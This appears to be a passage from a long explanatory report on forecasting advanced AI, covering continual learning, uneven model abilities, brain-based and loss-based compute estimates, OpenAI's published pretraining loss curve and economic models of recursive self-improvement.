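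Companies therefore rely on workarounds. A model can read a long record of earlier work before it answers, but the record's length is limited, and the model can lose track of details in the middle. It can also keep notes in files and look them up later. Faisal describes a method by Alexis Fox and colleagues that stores everything a model has seen and done in a game and lets the model search that history with code. The method won ARC Prize's award for the best paper in 2026. Developers can also add new lessons to the next model's training. The wait may be short, since OpenAI went from GPT-5.4 in March 2026 to GPT-6.2 in November, but the new model learns a lesson this way only if someone includes it.

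These methods can support very long projects. Alpöge's work with Claude produced more than 250,000 pages, far more than a model could read at once, so most of the results must have been carried from one week to the next in files. The methods suit mathematics because a proved lemma can be written down in full. A good nurse, however, takes years to learn to sense that a patient is about to get worse, and would struggle to write that down for a successor.

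Research on changing the parameters themselves has made some headway. Jessy Lin and colleagues at Meta reported in 2025 that ordinary retraining on new facts cut a model's score on an older set of questions by 89 per cent, while changing only a few memory entries specific to the new facts cut it by 11 per cent. In 2026, the clearest gains came from *test-time adaptation*, in which a system adjusts itself to each new task while working on it. Faisal credits this with part of the year's progress on the ARC tests. A system that adapts to one puzzle and then starts afresh on the next learns quickly but accumulates nothing. No widely used model yet keeps learning from its work for months, as an employee would.

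Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, puts this first among the things AI still lacks. In an April 2026 interview, he named continual learning, memory and consistent reasoning as problems that he thinks must be solved to reach AGI, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. He evidently thinks they can be solved, since he has been moving his forecast for AGI closer. One could reply that he asks for too much, because a machine that did superhuman work with the help of good notes would still be superhuman even if it started each day with the same parameters. That reply is convincing for jobs whose lessons can be written down, but much less so for the nurse's job.

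Richard Sutton has a deeper objection, which is that language models learn mostly from what people have written and too little from the results of their own actions. R&D World quotes him saluting Gary Marcus, the cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the field, for his case against language models, and presents this as a reversal. Yet the objection is consistent with Sutton's well-known essay *The Bitter Lesson*, which argued that general methods that exploit more computing win in the end, and recommended search and learning. The best answer to him is that reinforcement learning on proofs and programs does teach models from results, and that the systems that made the discoveries of 2026 belong to that tradition as much as to the imitation of text. Sutton can accept this and still object that models stop learning once they are deployed, which is true of current products.

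### Uneven ability

Marcus bases his own case on the mistakes language models make. In an October 2025 lecture at the Royal Society, reported by R&D World, he called the models "deeply flawed imitators" and said they fail on kinds of things they weren't trained on, a problem he had written about in 1998. His examples included models that could not label the parts of an elephant, drew five hands when asked for three, and produced dangerous wiring diagrams. He thinks the mind has many parts that work in different ways, and that one method of predicting sequences can't substitute for all of them.

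The lecture predates the models that solved ARC-AGI-3 and the Riemann hypothesis, and a model's mistake about an elephant did not limit what it could do on other tasks. Marcus could claim, with some justification, that the proofs support the hybrid systems he favours, since Lean is a traditional, rule-based program. But Claude wrote the Lean code and Astra wrote its own maze-solver, whereas the designers of hybrid systems have usually built such parts in by hand.

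His objection still holds only in that AI's abilities are uneven. Even OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, calls them "very jagged". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that the success rates of the company's agents on AI research tasks range from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that serves finished models.

Models are also inconsistent in declining questions they can't answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis takes the factual questions that a model fails to answer correctly and calculates the share it answered wrongly instead of declining, which it calls the "hallucination rate". A model that answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 20 wrong and declines 20 has a rate of 50 per cent, although only a fifth of its responses were false. TNW reports that Astra brought OpenAI's rate down from 92 to 51 per cent, so Astra still guessed on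 about half of the questions it failed to answer correctly.

Such a large drop from one model to the next suggests that the technology itself doesn't determine how often a model guesses. The rate probably depends a lot on whether training rewards a model for admitting ignorance. A low rate doesn't demonstrate knowledge, though, since a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero.

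When Brockman and Jensen Huang of NVIDIA said in September 2026 that AGI had arrived with Astra, neither defined the term. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) responded by comparing Astra's results with the tests researchers have proposed over the years. It lists 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but 72.6 per cent on a test of computer use and 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench. Astra has no results on some of the proposed tests. The evidence for Turing's imitation game comes from earlier GPT models.

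The comparison includes ten tasks that Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage drew up, with success at eight or more counting as strong evidence that an AI is "general". AGI Society also warns against crediting one model with another's achievements. OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, appeared within days of the claims about Astra. A more capable internal model had found the proof, and Astra turned it into a form that a computer could check.

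## How much computing would replication take?

Test results describe models that already exist. To predict when a system will be able to do what people do, a forecaster also needs to estimate how much computing it would take, usually as the number of FLOP needed to train it. The older method bases this estimate on the number of operations the brain performs. A newer one, the *Direct Approach*, starts from a language model's loss and estimates how far it must fall before a reader could no longer tell the model's writing from a person's.

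### Counting the brain's operations

In *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?* (1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec began with the retina, because engineers had already written programs that do a similar job. His estimate has three steps:

1. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second.
2. A robot's vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, which makes 10^9 instructions a second.
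3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it should take about 10^14 instructions a second.

Moravec expected cheap computers to reach this speed in the 2020s, and a good gaming graphics card now comes close. The third step is the weak one because it assumes that the rest of the brain does about as much useful computation per cubic centimetre as the retina.

Joseph Carlsmith compared several estimation methods in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. One multiplies three uncertain numbers. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the junctions between neurons. Each passes on perhaps 0.1 to 1 signals a second, and imitating the effect of one signal might take 1 to 100 FLOP. The product is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP a second.

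Physics puts a rough upper limit on how much computing the brain can do. Erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least 3×10^−21 joules, and the brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can't erase more than about 7×10^21 bits a second. Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP a second was more likely than not enough to match the brain's performance, and gave less than a 10 per cent chance that matching it would take more than 10^21.

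A single Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, does about 10^15 operations a second at the precision common in AI training. But Carlsmith was estimating the computing needed to *run* something as capable as a brain, given the right software. Engineers find that software by training, which takes much more computing.

### From a brain to a training bill

Ajeya Cotra, then also at Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate that bill in a long draft report of 2020, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*. TAI is *transformative AI*, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her anchors are biological quantities that might indicate how much training it needs:

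- The lifetime anchor is the computing that a brain does while its owner grows up. At 10^15 FLOP a second for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, that is 10^24 FLOP.
- The evolution anchor is the computing that all animals' nervous systems have done since the first neurons. At 10^25 FLOP a second for a billion years, it comes to over 10^41.
- The genome anchor assumes a model with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes.
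- Three neural network anchors assume a model that does about as much computing per second as the brain, and use the record of machine learning to estimate how much training it would need.

The neural network anchors differ in how long it takes to find out whether the model did well. A guess at the next word can be checked at once, while the results of running a company may take a year to appear. Cotra called this delay the *effective horizon length*. When it is longer, each lesson takes more computing, because the model has to keep running until the result comes in.

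Cotra gave about two-thirds of the total weight to the neural network anchors. She then combined the result with forecasts of chip prices, spending and how quickly better methods would reduce the computing needed. Her median date for transformative AI was about 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to about 2040.

Yudkowsky objected in 2021 that we can learn little from how much computing a brain uses about how much a differently designed program would need. The anchors don't require a model to think as people do, but they assume that matching human competence would take a similar amount of computing. In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) object that Cotra's distribution of possible computing requirements covers more than 20 orders of magnitude. They also object that models of this type usually forecast only human-level AI, so they make no earlier predictions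 that anyone could check along the way.

GPT-4 provides a rough test of the lifetime anchor. According to Yuxi Liu's *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test*, its training took about 2×10^25 FLOP, twenty times the lifetime figure. GPT-4 did not match an educated adult across all intellectual work, so a lifetime's worth of computing was not enough with the methods of 2023. Cotra had thought this likely and had given the lifetime anchor little weight.

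Scott Alexander looked back at Cotra's report in 2026. He thought much of its framework had held up, and that the parameter she got wrong was algorithmic progress, the rate at which better methods reduce the computing needed for a given result. She had assumed the requirement would halve every two or three years. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three later estimates for language models, which put the halving time at 6, 7½ and 8 months.

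If the computing requirement halves every two and a half years, it falls about fivefold in six years; if it halves every eight months, it falls about five hundredfold. A forecaster who accepted all of Cotra's anchors in 2020, and whose only error was using the slower rate instead of the faster one, would by now overestimate the computing needed for transformative AI by a factor of about a hundred. An estimate in FLOP is therefore hard to interpret unless it states which year's methods it assumes.

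### How long could a machine pass for a person?

The Direct Approach estimates how much computing it would take to replicate human behaviour. Barnett and Besiroglu imagine a judge who reads a stream of text, one token at a time, and has to decide whether a person or a machine wrote it. The better the machine imitates people, the more the judge has to read before deciding.

1. The judge starts with even odds.
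2. Each new token multiplies the odds that the writer is human by P(token | human) / P(token | machine).
3. In logarithms, multiplying becomes adding, so the judge keeps a running total that starts at 0.
4. When the text is human, the average amount that each token adds is the machine's loss minus the entropy of human text. This is the divergence, or shortfall.
5. The judge stops at odds of 10 to 1, when the total reaches ln 10, or about 2.30. That takes about ln 10 / shortfall tokens.
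6. A human judge is slower than an ideal one by some factor s.

The number of tokens that the judge needs, k, is therefore

k ≈ s × ln 10 / (L − E)

where L is the machine's loss and E is the entropy, both in *nats* per token. A nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms, and equals about 1.44 bits.

In the earlier example, people end the sentence with "tea" or "coffee" equally often, but the model gives "tea" a probability of only 25 per cent. An ideal judge who reads "tea" doubles the odds that a person wrote it, and one who reads "coffee" multiplies them by two-thirds. If a person is writing, the two words are equally common, so the running total rises by ½ ln 2 + ½ ln ⅔, or 0.144 nats a sentence on average. It reaches 2.30 after about 16 such sentences. Each "coffee" lowers the total, and a run of them can lead even an ideal judge to the wrong verdict. Barnett and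 Besiroglu's fuller formula allows for such errors, which shortens the average reading by 18 per cent at these odds.

The factor s is needed because no human judge knows how often people write "forty cats", let alone how often a particular model does. A judge who draws only a fiftieth of the proper conclusion from each token, or who notices only one clue in fifty, needs on average fifty times as much text as an ideal judge.

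Two assumptions in the derivation are questionable. It treats language as a process whose statistics settle down over a long text, although a novel's last page may depend on its first. Barnett and Besiroglu admit that this is only an approximation. Step 4 also describes a judge reading *human* text, because that is what a model's loss measures, but a machine trying to pass as human has to write its own. The evidence per token then depends on how surprising the machine's text would be coming from a person, which the loss doesn't measure. *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* takes the two quantities to be nearly equal once the machine is close to human. That is reasonable for a very good model, but much less so for one that predicts each token well when given the correct text so far and makes mistakes when it has to continue from its own output.

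### The price of a scientific paper

To turn k into computing, the approach needs a scaling law. The best known came from Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind in 2022, and people call it the Chinchilla law after the model they trained along with it:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants that the team fitted to many small training runs. E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited parameters and data, which the team estimated at 1.69 nats per token. The second term is the loss due to the model's limited size, and the third is the loss due to limited data. Training takes about 6ND FLOP, so for any compute budget, one combination of model size and amount of text gives the lowest loss.

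With the best division, Liu's version of the fit is

shortfall = 1070 / C^0.154

where C is the computing in FLOP. Ten times as much computing removes about 30 per cent of the shortfall, and halving it takes about 90 times as much.

At GPT-4's 2×10^25 FLOP, C^0.154 is about 7,900, so the shortfall is 0.136 nats per token, close to the figure for the tea drinkers. An ideal judge needs 2.30/0.136, or about 17 tokens, to identify the machine. A judge 53 times slower needs about 900 tokens, or a page and a half.

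Liu suggests treating peer review as a Turing test and asking how much computing it would take to train a model whose papers pass. For a paper of 10,000 tokens (about 8,500 words) and a judge 53 times slower than the ideal, the judge must not reach 10-to-1 odds before the end, so the model's shortfall can be at most 53 × 2.30 / 10,000, or 0.0122 per token. Dividing 1,070 by 0.0122 gives about 88,000, and raising that to the power 1/0.154 gives about 10^32 FLOP, a million times the 10^26 FLOP that the largest training runs probably passed in 2025.

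With a sharper judge, only 10 times slower than the ideal, the price is about 6×10^36 FLOP, or roughly 10^37. The same calculation for other lengths gives:

| Judge's slowness | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2×10^30 FLOP | 6×10^36 FLOP | 2×10^43 FLOP |
| 53 times | 4×10^25 FLOP | 1×10^32 FLOP | 4×10^38 FLOP |
| 290 times | 6×10^20 FLOP | 2×10^27 FLOP | 6×10^33 FLOP |

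The results are this sensitive because the exponent is small. Reducing the required shortfall by some factor multiplies the computing needed by that factor raised to the power 6.5, so a judge ten times sharper, or a text ten times longer, requires about three million times as much computing.

Nobody has measured the slowness properly. The figure of 53 is the median of a distribution based on an internal poll, with a 15th percentile of about 10 and an 85th percentile of about 290. The table's three rows use these values, and the computing needed for the same paper varies by more than nine orders of magnitude across them. Barnett and Besiroglu were also unsure how long a text a transformative model would have to sustain, with a central range of about 3,000 to 142,000 tokens. In the resulting distribution, there was a noticeable probability that companies had already used enough computing, so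 they had to adjust it to reflect that transformative AI had not arrived.

Liu tried to estimate s from *Human or Not?*, a 2023 online game in which people chatted for two minutes and then guessed whether the other side was a bot. He estimated that each side wrote 30 to 50 tokens and that people guessed correctly 60 to 70 per cent of the time. This implies that they gathered about 0.01 to 0.03 nats of evidence per token, against 0.14 for an ideal judge of GPT-4, so s would be between 5 and 14. That range points to the end of the table where replication takes the most compute. But players could ask questions designed to expose a bot, which should yield more evidence per token than reading a paper does. The game also used several bots, and Liu had a training compute figure for only one of them. A passive reader may well be much slower, given how badly people did when Shlegeris and colleagues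 asked them to predict web text.

The scaling law is another source of error. In 2024 Besiroglu, Barnett and two colleagues tried to reproduce the Chinchilla fit and found that the published constants matched the original data poorly. Their own constants raise the exponent from 0.154 to about 0.178. With the judge at 53, refitting the same experiments lowers the estimated compute for the paper about a hundredfold, from 10^32 to about 10^30 FLOP.

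The accuracy of the fitted floor matters even more as models improve. The 10^32-FLOP model's predicted shortfall of 0.0122 is less than 1 per cent of the 1.69 floor. If the true entropy of the text were 1 per cent below that floor and the predicted losses were otherwise correct, the model's shortfall would be 0.029, and the judge would catch it after about 4,200 tokens instead of 10,000. Liu notes that the floor was published without error bars. No affordable experiment would measure it well enough, because all the runs used in the fit had losses far above it.

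Liu estimates that a scaled-up GPT that produces humanlike papers would cost about 200 years of world GDP, and he concludes that the first AGI will almost certainly not be a scaled-up GPT. His cost estimate depends on the same guesses. If a dollar buys about 10^18 FLOP, roughly what rented chips deliver, a model that needs 10^32 FLOP would cost about one year of world GDP, and one that needs 10^37 FLOP would cost tens of thousands of years of it.

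### Why the price is a ceiling

Liu's conclusion and price apply to one method of building AGI, not to AGI in general. Barnett and Besiroglu present their estimate as an upper bound because being indistinguishable from a competent person is sufficient for competence but not necessary. Their example is a chess model that a grandmaster would need 250 moves, on average, to tell from a human grandmaster. Few games last that long, so the model must play about as well as a grandmaster. The chess engine Leela is at least as strong, but a grandmaster would identify it within a game or two.

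*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes, for another purpose, an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. The model gives probability zero to every word containing a Z, so its loss on ordinary text is infinite. An ideal judge would know that a text was written by a human rather than the model as soon as it contained a word like "zebra". The Direct Approach would therefore put the model infinitely far from replicating people, even though it could do nearly any job that people do.

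The bound is less firm than it sounds. An ideal judge who read the whole 10,000-token paper would have 122 nats of evidence that a model wrote it, or odds of about 10^53 to 1. The paper passes only because the human judge misses nearly all of that evidence. The model may still be a competent scientist if the judge misses only an odd preference for semicolons. But the judge could also miss a false step in a proof, which takes up a few tokens and barely affects the per-token average. Assuming a slower judge therefore lowers the compute estimate but also weakens the inference from passing to competence. With an ideal judge the inference would be sound, but a 10,000-token paper would then require about 2×10^43 FLOP, more than Cotra's estimate for the whole of evolution.

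Models have already achieved a lot with much less computing. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took under 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took far less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on figures from Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan. On the Chinchilla fit, the 53-times-slower judge could tell a model trained on 10^26 FLOP from a human after about 1,150 tokens. Yet Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis that year, though the Claude model involved may have been one that took more than 10^26 FLOP.

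This is consistent with the Direct Approach, which gives only an upper bound on the computing needed. Better methods explain part of the difference. If the computing needed has halved every eight months since the Chinchilla paper, the 10^32 needed in 2022 would now be about 10^30. That still leaves a factor of ten thousand, most of which probably comes from what the approach leaves out. Reinforcement learning rewards a proof for being correct, even if its style is unmistakably mechanical. A model can also use more computing on each problem after training, which an estimate of training compute doesn't include.

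The upper bound therefore does little to rule out early dates. Imitating people well enough to pass for them is harder than doing their work, so a forecaster who treats 10^32 FLOP as the *expected* requirement for human-level AI will predict too late a date. The size of the error depends on how much harder imitation is. The approach does offer a limited answer to someone who thinks that no amount of scaling would ever be enough. If the scaling law continued to hold, some finite amount of computing would produce a machine whose papers a given reviewer could not tell from a scientist's.

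### A loss record from inside a laboratory

For years, outsiders had to rely on laws fitted to small models, because the leading companies kept the losses of their large ones secret. In November 2026, OpenAI published its own record in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a post by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The company had measured how well each of its pretrained models predicts a fixed sample of its internal code, which it had kept out of the training data. Three points on the curve show the scale:

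| Model | Loss | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | about 0.76 | A run of solutions to open mathematical problems |

If these losses are in nats, the model typically gave the correct next token a probability of 37 per cent at the first point, 40 at the second and 47 at the third. This change is modest compared with the progress from the first ChatGPT to solving problems that mathematicians had thought about for years. That fits Gwern's prediction that the last fractions of a bit would require the deepest learning, though the record can't show that the lower loss caused the new abilities.

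Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between losses of 0.70 and 0.68, but he doesn't know what they will be. He also stresses that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Yudkowsky agreed in a reply to the post: "Not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where". The Direct Approach tried to make such predictions by translating a loss into the length of text that would pass as human writing. Judging by the record, knowing that length is far from enough to predict when a model will start to prove theorems.

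#### The limits OpenAI states

Pachocki lists four weaknesses of loss as a measure. Companies test on different data, so their losses are hard to compare. Loss doesn't correspond directly to any task people care about. It leaves out everything a model gains after pretraining. Finally, nobody knows the lowest loss a model could reach.

No one can apply the Direct Approach to OpenAI's numbers because the floor is unknown. If the floor for this code is 0.50, the shortfall fell from 0.49 to 0.26 between GPT-3.5 and the model with a loss of 0.76, and an ideal judge would need 9 tokens instead of 5 to tell the model from OpenAI's programmers, about twice as many. If the floor is 0.70, the shortfall fell from 0.29 to 0.06, and the judge would need 38 tokens instead of 8, about five times as many. Pachocki points out that as losses get close to the floor, progress will look slower on the graph even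 though each small gain corresponds to a larger increase in ability.

The omission of later training is the more serious weakness for anyone pricing competence. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, answered OpenAI by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve. He calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but emphasises that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning at all. IT之家 reports his comparison of OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number:

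| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 was the best of the four models at predicting text but only the third most capable. Much of o3's advantage over GPT-4o came from reinforcement learning, as *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) also notes. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140.

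An estimate of the required computing based on pretraining loss would have missed nearly all of this. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that further training alone could turn one of today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher. If they are right, the necessary pretraining has already been done, and none of these methods estimates how much computing the further training would take.

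#### A sevenfold acceleration

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's curve, leaving out the company's unreleased internal model. (This is the same Ajeya Cotra, now at the evaluation organisation METR.) Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and then by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. At the new rate, loss would take five to six months to fall from 0.76 to Pachocki's next window.

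Under ordinary scaling laws, the loss curve should flatten near the bottom. If each tenfold increase in computing removes about 30 per cent of the remaining shortfall, each increase lowers the loss by less than the one before. A curve that steepens near the bottom therefore means that computing grew much faster than before, that the methods improved, or both.

However, the two-line fit may exaggerate the change. In *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that the jump fits what was already publicly known. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, then described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, the curve is steep because OpenAI is catching up, and it should flatten once the backlog of research is used up.

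The numbers give this reading some support. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz observes that pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Spread over the roughly three and a half years after GPT-4's release, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 averages about 0.04 a year, which is twice the earlier rate instead of seven times. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and in smaller part to automation. Catching up would still leave OpenAI with much better models than it had in 2025, but less than one year of data is too little to justify extending the steep line for years.

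#### Ord's doubt about the measurement

The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz, who reports this, doubts it but accepts it is possible because OpenAI admits that its sample of held-out code is small. OpenAI tested every model on the same sample, so a few unusually hard files would raise all the losses together and leave the trend mostly intact. A small sample could still mislead if it over-represented the kind of code that recent models were trained on most.

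A change of tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, could also change the shape of the curve. OpenAI switched to a new one with GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz passes on a concern that the graph may not correct for this. Suppose the old tokeniser cut a file into 1,000 tokens, and a model predicted them with a loss of 0.90 nats per token, or 900 nats for the whole file. If the new one cuts the same file into 950 longer tokens, a model that predicts the file equally well has a loss of 0.947. The switch would have hidden an improvement of almost 0.05, which is about two years' progress at the earlier rate. This would make progress before 2026 look slower than it was, but it wouldn't explain the fall since then unless OpenAI changed its tokeniser again.

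Microsoft has come closest to providing an outside check. With OpenAI's permission, it ran its own pretrained model, MAI-2 Base, on the same code with the same tokeniser. It reported a loss of 0.819, close to that of the model underneath GPT-5.6 Sol. Because another company's model also had a loss far below GPT-4's, the recent drop is less likely to merely reflect OpenAI's models becoming better fitted to OpenAI's code. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggests that companies report bits per byte of text in future, because a file's length in bytes doesn't depend on the tokeniser.

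## From machine researchers to superhuman AI

Step 4 of the argument for superhuman AI holds that AI systems able to do the work of AI researchers would speed up the field enough to bring superhuman AI soon. The systems needn't be better than people for this to begin, because their owner could run so many copies. Step 4 therefore depends on the number of copies as well as how good each one is, and losses and benchmark scores measure only the latter.

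### Copies of a good researcher

A person takes about twenty-five years to become a researcher. A company that has trained a model can copy it in minutes, and only its chips limit how many copies it can run at once. In this example, all the inputs are invented:

1. A company's chips carry out 10^21 operations a second, about what a million H100s could do at full capacity.
2. Its model is as good as a skilled researcher and needs 2×10^12 operations per token. The chips can therefore produce 10^21 / (2×10^12), or 5×10^8, tokens a second.
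3. Working at a researcher's pace takes ten tokens a second.
4. The chips can therefore run 5×10^8 / 10, or 50 million, workers.

A person with a forty-hour job works less than a quarter of the hours in a week, so 50 million workers that never stop would work as many hours as about 210 million people. If the hardware allowed it, the company could instead run 500,000 copies a hundred times as fast, and each would do a year's thinking in under four days. For comparison, Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* puts the staff of each leading laboratory in the single-digit thousands and predicts that AI will raise their effective workforces to hundreds of thousands within a year or two.

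The least certain input is the ten tokens a second, since nobody knows how many tokens a piece of research takes. If the model needs a hundred times as many tokens as in the example, the number of workers falls to 500,000. Chips also rarely run at full capacity, and the company needs some of them for customers and experiments. A copy is only worth running while it costs less than the person it replaces. The Decoder describes a metric METR introduced to find the point at which agents become more expensive than people.

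The example also treats 50 million copies of one model like 50 million different people. Copies with the same training tend to miss the same things, so the thousandth copy to look at a problem may add very little. A large group of good researchers also may not include a great one, though search and rewards for success can make a system better than the people it learned from.

### The argument for an explosion

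Copying alone would give a field many more workers. The argument for an intelligence explosion adds that the workers would improve themselves. The statistician I. J. Good, a wartime colleague of Turing's, set it out in 1965:

1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine, one that far surpasses anybody at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
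4. There would then be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

In 1993 the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge predicted that the technology to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if such intelligence arrived after 2030. He expected extremely fast change to follow. People solve problems much faster than natural selection because they can test ideas in their imagination without waiting for generations to live and die. Vinge thought machines that could run such tests far faster would outpace people in the same way.

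Good's argument starts with a machine already more intelligent than any person. In 2010, Chalmers added the stage before that. His first premise is that people will build AI as intelligent as they are. The second is that this will soon lead to AI more intelligent than any person, and the third is that such AI will soon lead to AI that is vastly more intelligent still. All three premises assume that nothing prevents these developments.

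Chalmers's second premise depends on how people reach human-level AI. Having children also produces human-level intelligence, but parents can't refine the process to produce greater-than-human intelligence. Engineers can improve a training method, or give it more data and computing power. To support the third premise, Chalmers assumes that any gain in intelligence brings at least a proportional gain in the ability to design intelligent systems.

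Chalmers also describes a *speed explosion*, in which the machines get faster without getting smarter. Suppose computers double in speed after every two years of research, and the researchers are programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years. The programs then do two years' work in one year, and after the next doubling they do it in six months. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 4, the speed would in theory become infinite after four years.

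This calculation assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of work. The philosopher David Thorstad objects that ideas get harder to find, because researchers use up the easy ones first. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from the early 1970s, but the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues found that by 2014 it took about 18 times as many researchers to keep up that pace as it had at the start. Thorstad also argues that growth that has lasted for decades need not continue. Transistors cannot shrink below the size of atoms, for example, and one part of a process that does not speed up can hold back the rest.

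### Harder ideas against more researchers

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from a standard economic model of innovation that Charles Jones published in 1995. Written for software, it is

growth rate of S = k · R^λ · S^(−β)

S is the quality of the software, measured by how little computing it needs to reach a given level of ability. R is the research effort, and k is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps, and is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how much harder improvements become as the software gets better.

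With a fixed number of human researchers, progress slows as S rises. But if AI systems do all the research on a fixed set of chips, doubling the software's efficiency doubles the number of systems those chips can run, so R grows in proportion to S. The growth rate is then proportional to S^(λ−β), and progress speeds up if λ/β is greater than 1.

For example, suppose λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4. Each time S doubles, its growth rate rises by a factor of 2^0.2, or about 1.15, so each doubling takes 13 per cent less time than the last. If the first takes eight months, the formula implies infinitely many doublings within about 62 months. No real quantity becomes infinite, so the formula must stop applying before then. If the two exponents are swapped, each doubling takes 15 per cent longer than the last, and the software keeps improving but its growth rate falls.

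Researchers can estimate the ratio without knowing either exponent. When the growth rate of S stays constant, the extra effort must be exactly making up for the extra difficulty. It follows that

λ/β = growth rate of S / growth rate of R

Transistor counts on chips doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while research effort grew 18-fold, or about four doublings. The ratio is therefore around 5. Ideas did get harder to find, as Thorstad says, but each doubling of effort still produced about five doublings in transistor counts. Progress didn't explode, because better chips didn't bring a proportional increase in the number of chip designers. Thorstad is right that an explosion doesn't follow from Good's premises alone, but harder ideas don't rule one out either. His second objection is harder to answer with this model, which treats λ and β as constants and so assumes that the past pattern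 will persist.

For AI software, the ratio is much closer to 1. Cunningham and colleagues take research effort to have tripled each year, because the leading companies' staff and chips both grew at roughly that rate. They also collect several estimates of how fast software efficiency has grown. Dividing the logarithms gives these ratios:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | What the estimate covers | λ/β |
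|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | Pretraining of the largest models | 0.83 |
| 3 times | Pretraining | 1.00 |
| 3.5 times | All stages of training | 1.14 |
| 10 times | All stages of training | 2.10 |

Cunningham and colleagues use the second row, which puts the ratio on the dividing line. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports higher central estimates by Ho and Whitfill, between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. It concludes that diminishing returns would not prevent an explosion, though it notes that the data are limited and the models simplified. The estimates favor that conclusion, but a twofold uncertainty in the yearly gain is enough to change the predicted outcome from acceleration to decline.

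### The chips that experiments need

All these ratios concern how research effort affects software. They don't show that effort would grow in proportion to the software, because AI researchers also need computing power to test their ideas by training models. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into the final training of models, and the rest went into experiments and other development. Fifty million workers might therefore achieve very little if they had no chips for experiments.

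How serious this is depends on whether extra thought can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ. When it is above 1, the two inputs are substitutes, and having plenty of one can make up for a lack of the other. When it is below 1, they are complements, and whichever is scarce holds back the whole. Suppose that thought and experiments count equally, and that a laboratory multiplies its researchers without adding any computing:

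| Researchers | Research output if σ = 2 | Research output if σ = ½ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 30 | 1.98 |
| 1,000,000 | about 250,000 | 2.00 |

In the last column, a million times as many researchers can't do much more than double the output.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to determine which case holds by fitting two statistical models to data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. With the first, they found that computing and labour are substitutes. With the second, which accounted for the growing size of the best AI models, they found that the two are complements. Size matters because experiments at the scale of the best AI models need more computing as those models grow, so a laboratory with ten times the computing may be able to run no more of these experiments than before.

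The same data therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on whether researchers have to test ideas at full scale. Whitfill has also explained that the analysis assumes an AI that can fully replace a human researcher, so it doesn't predict how much today's assistants will speed up research.

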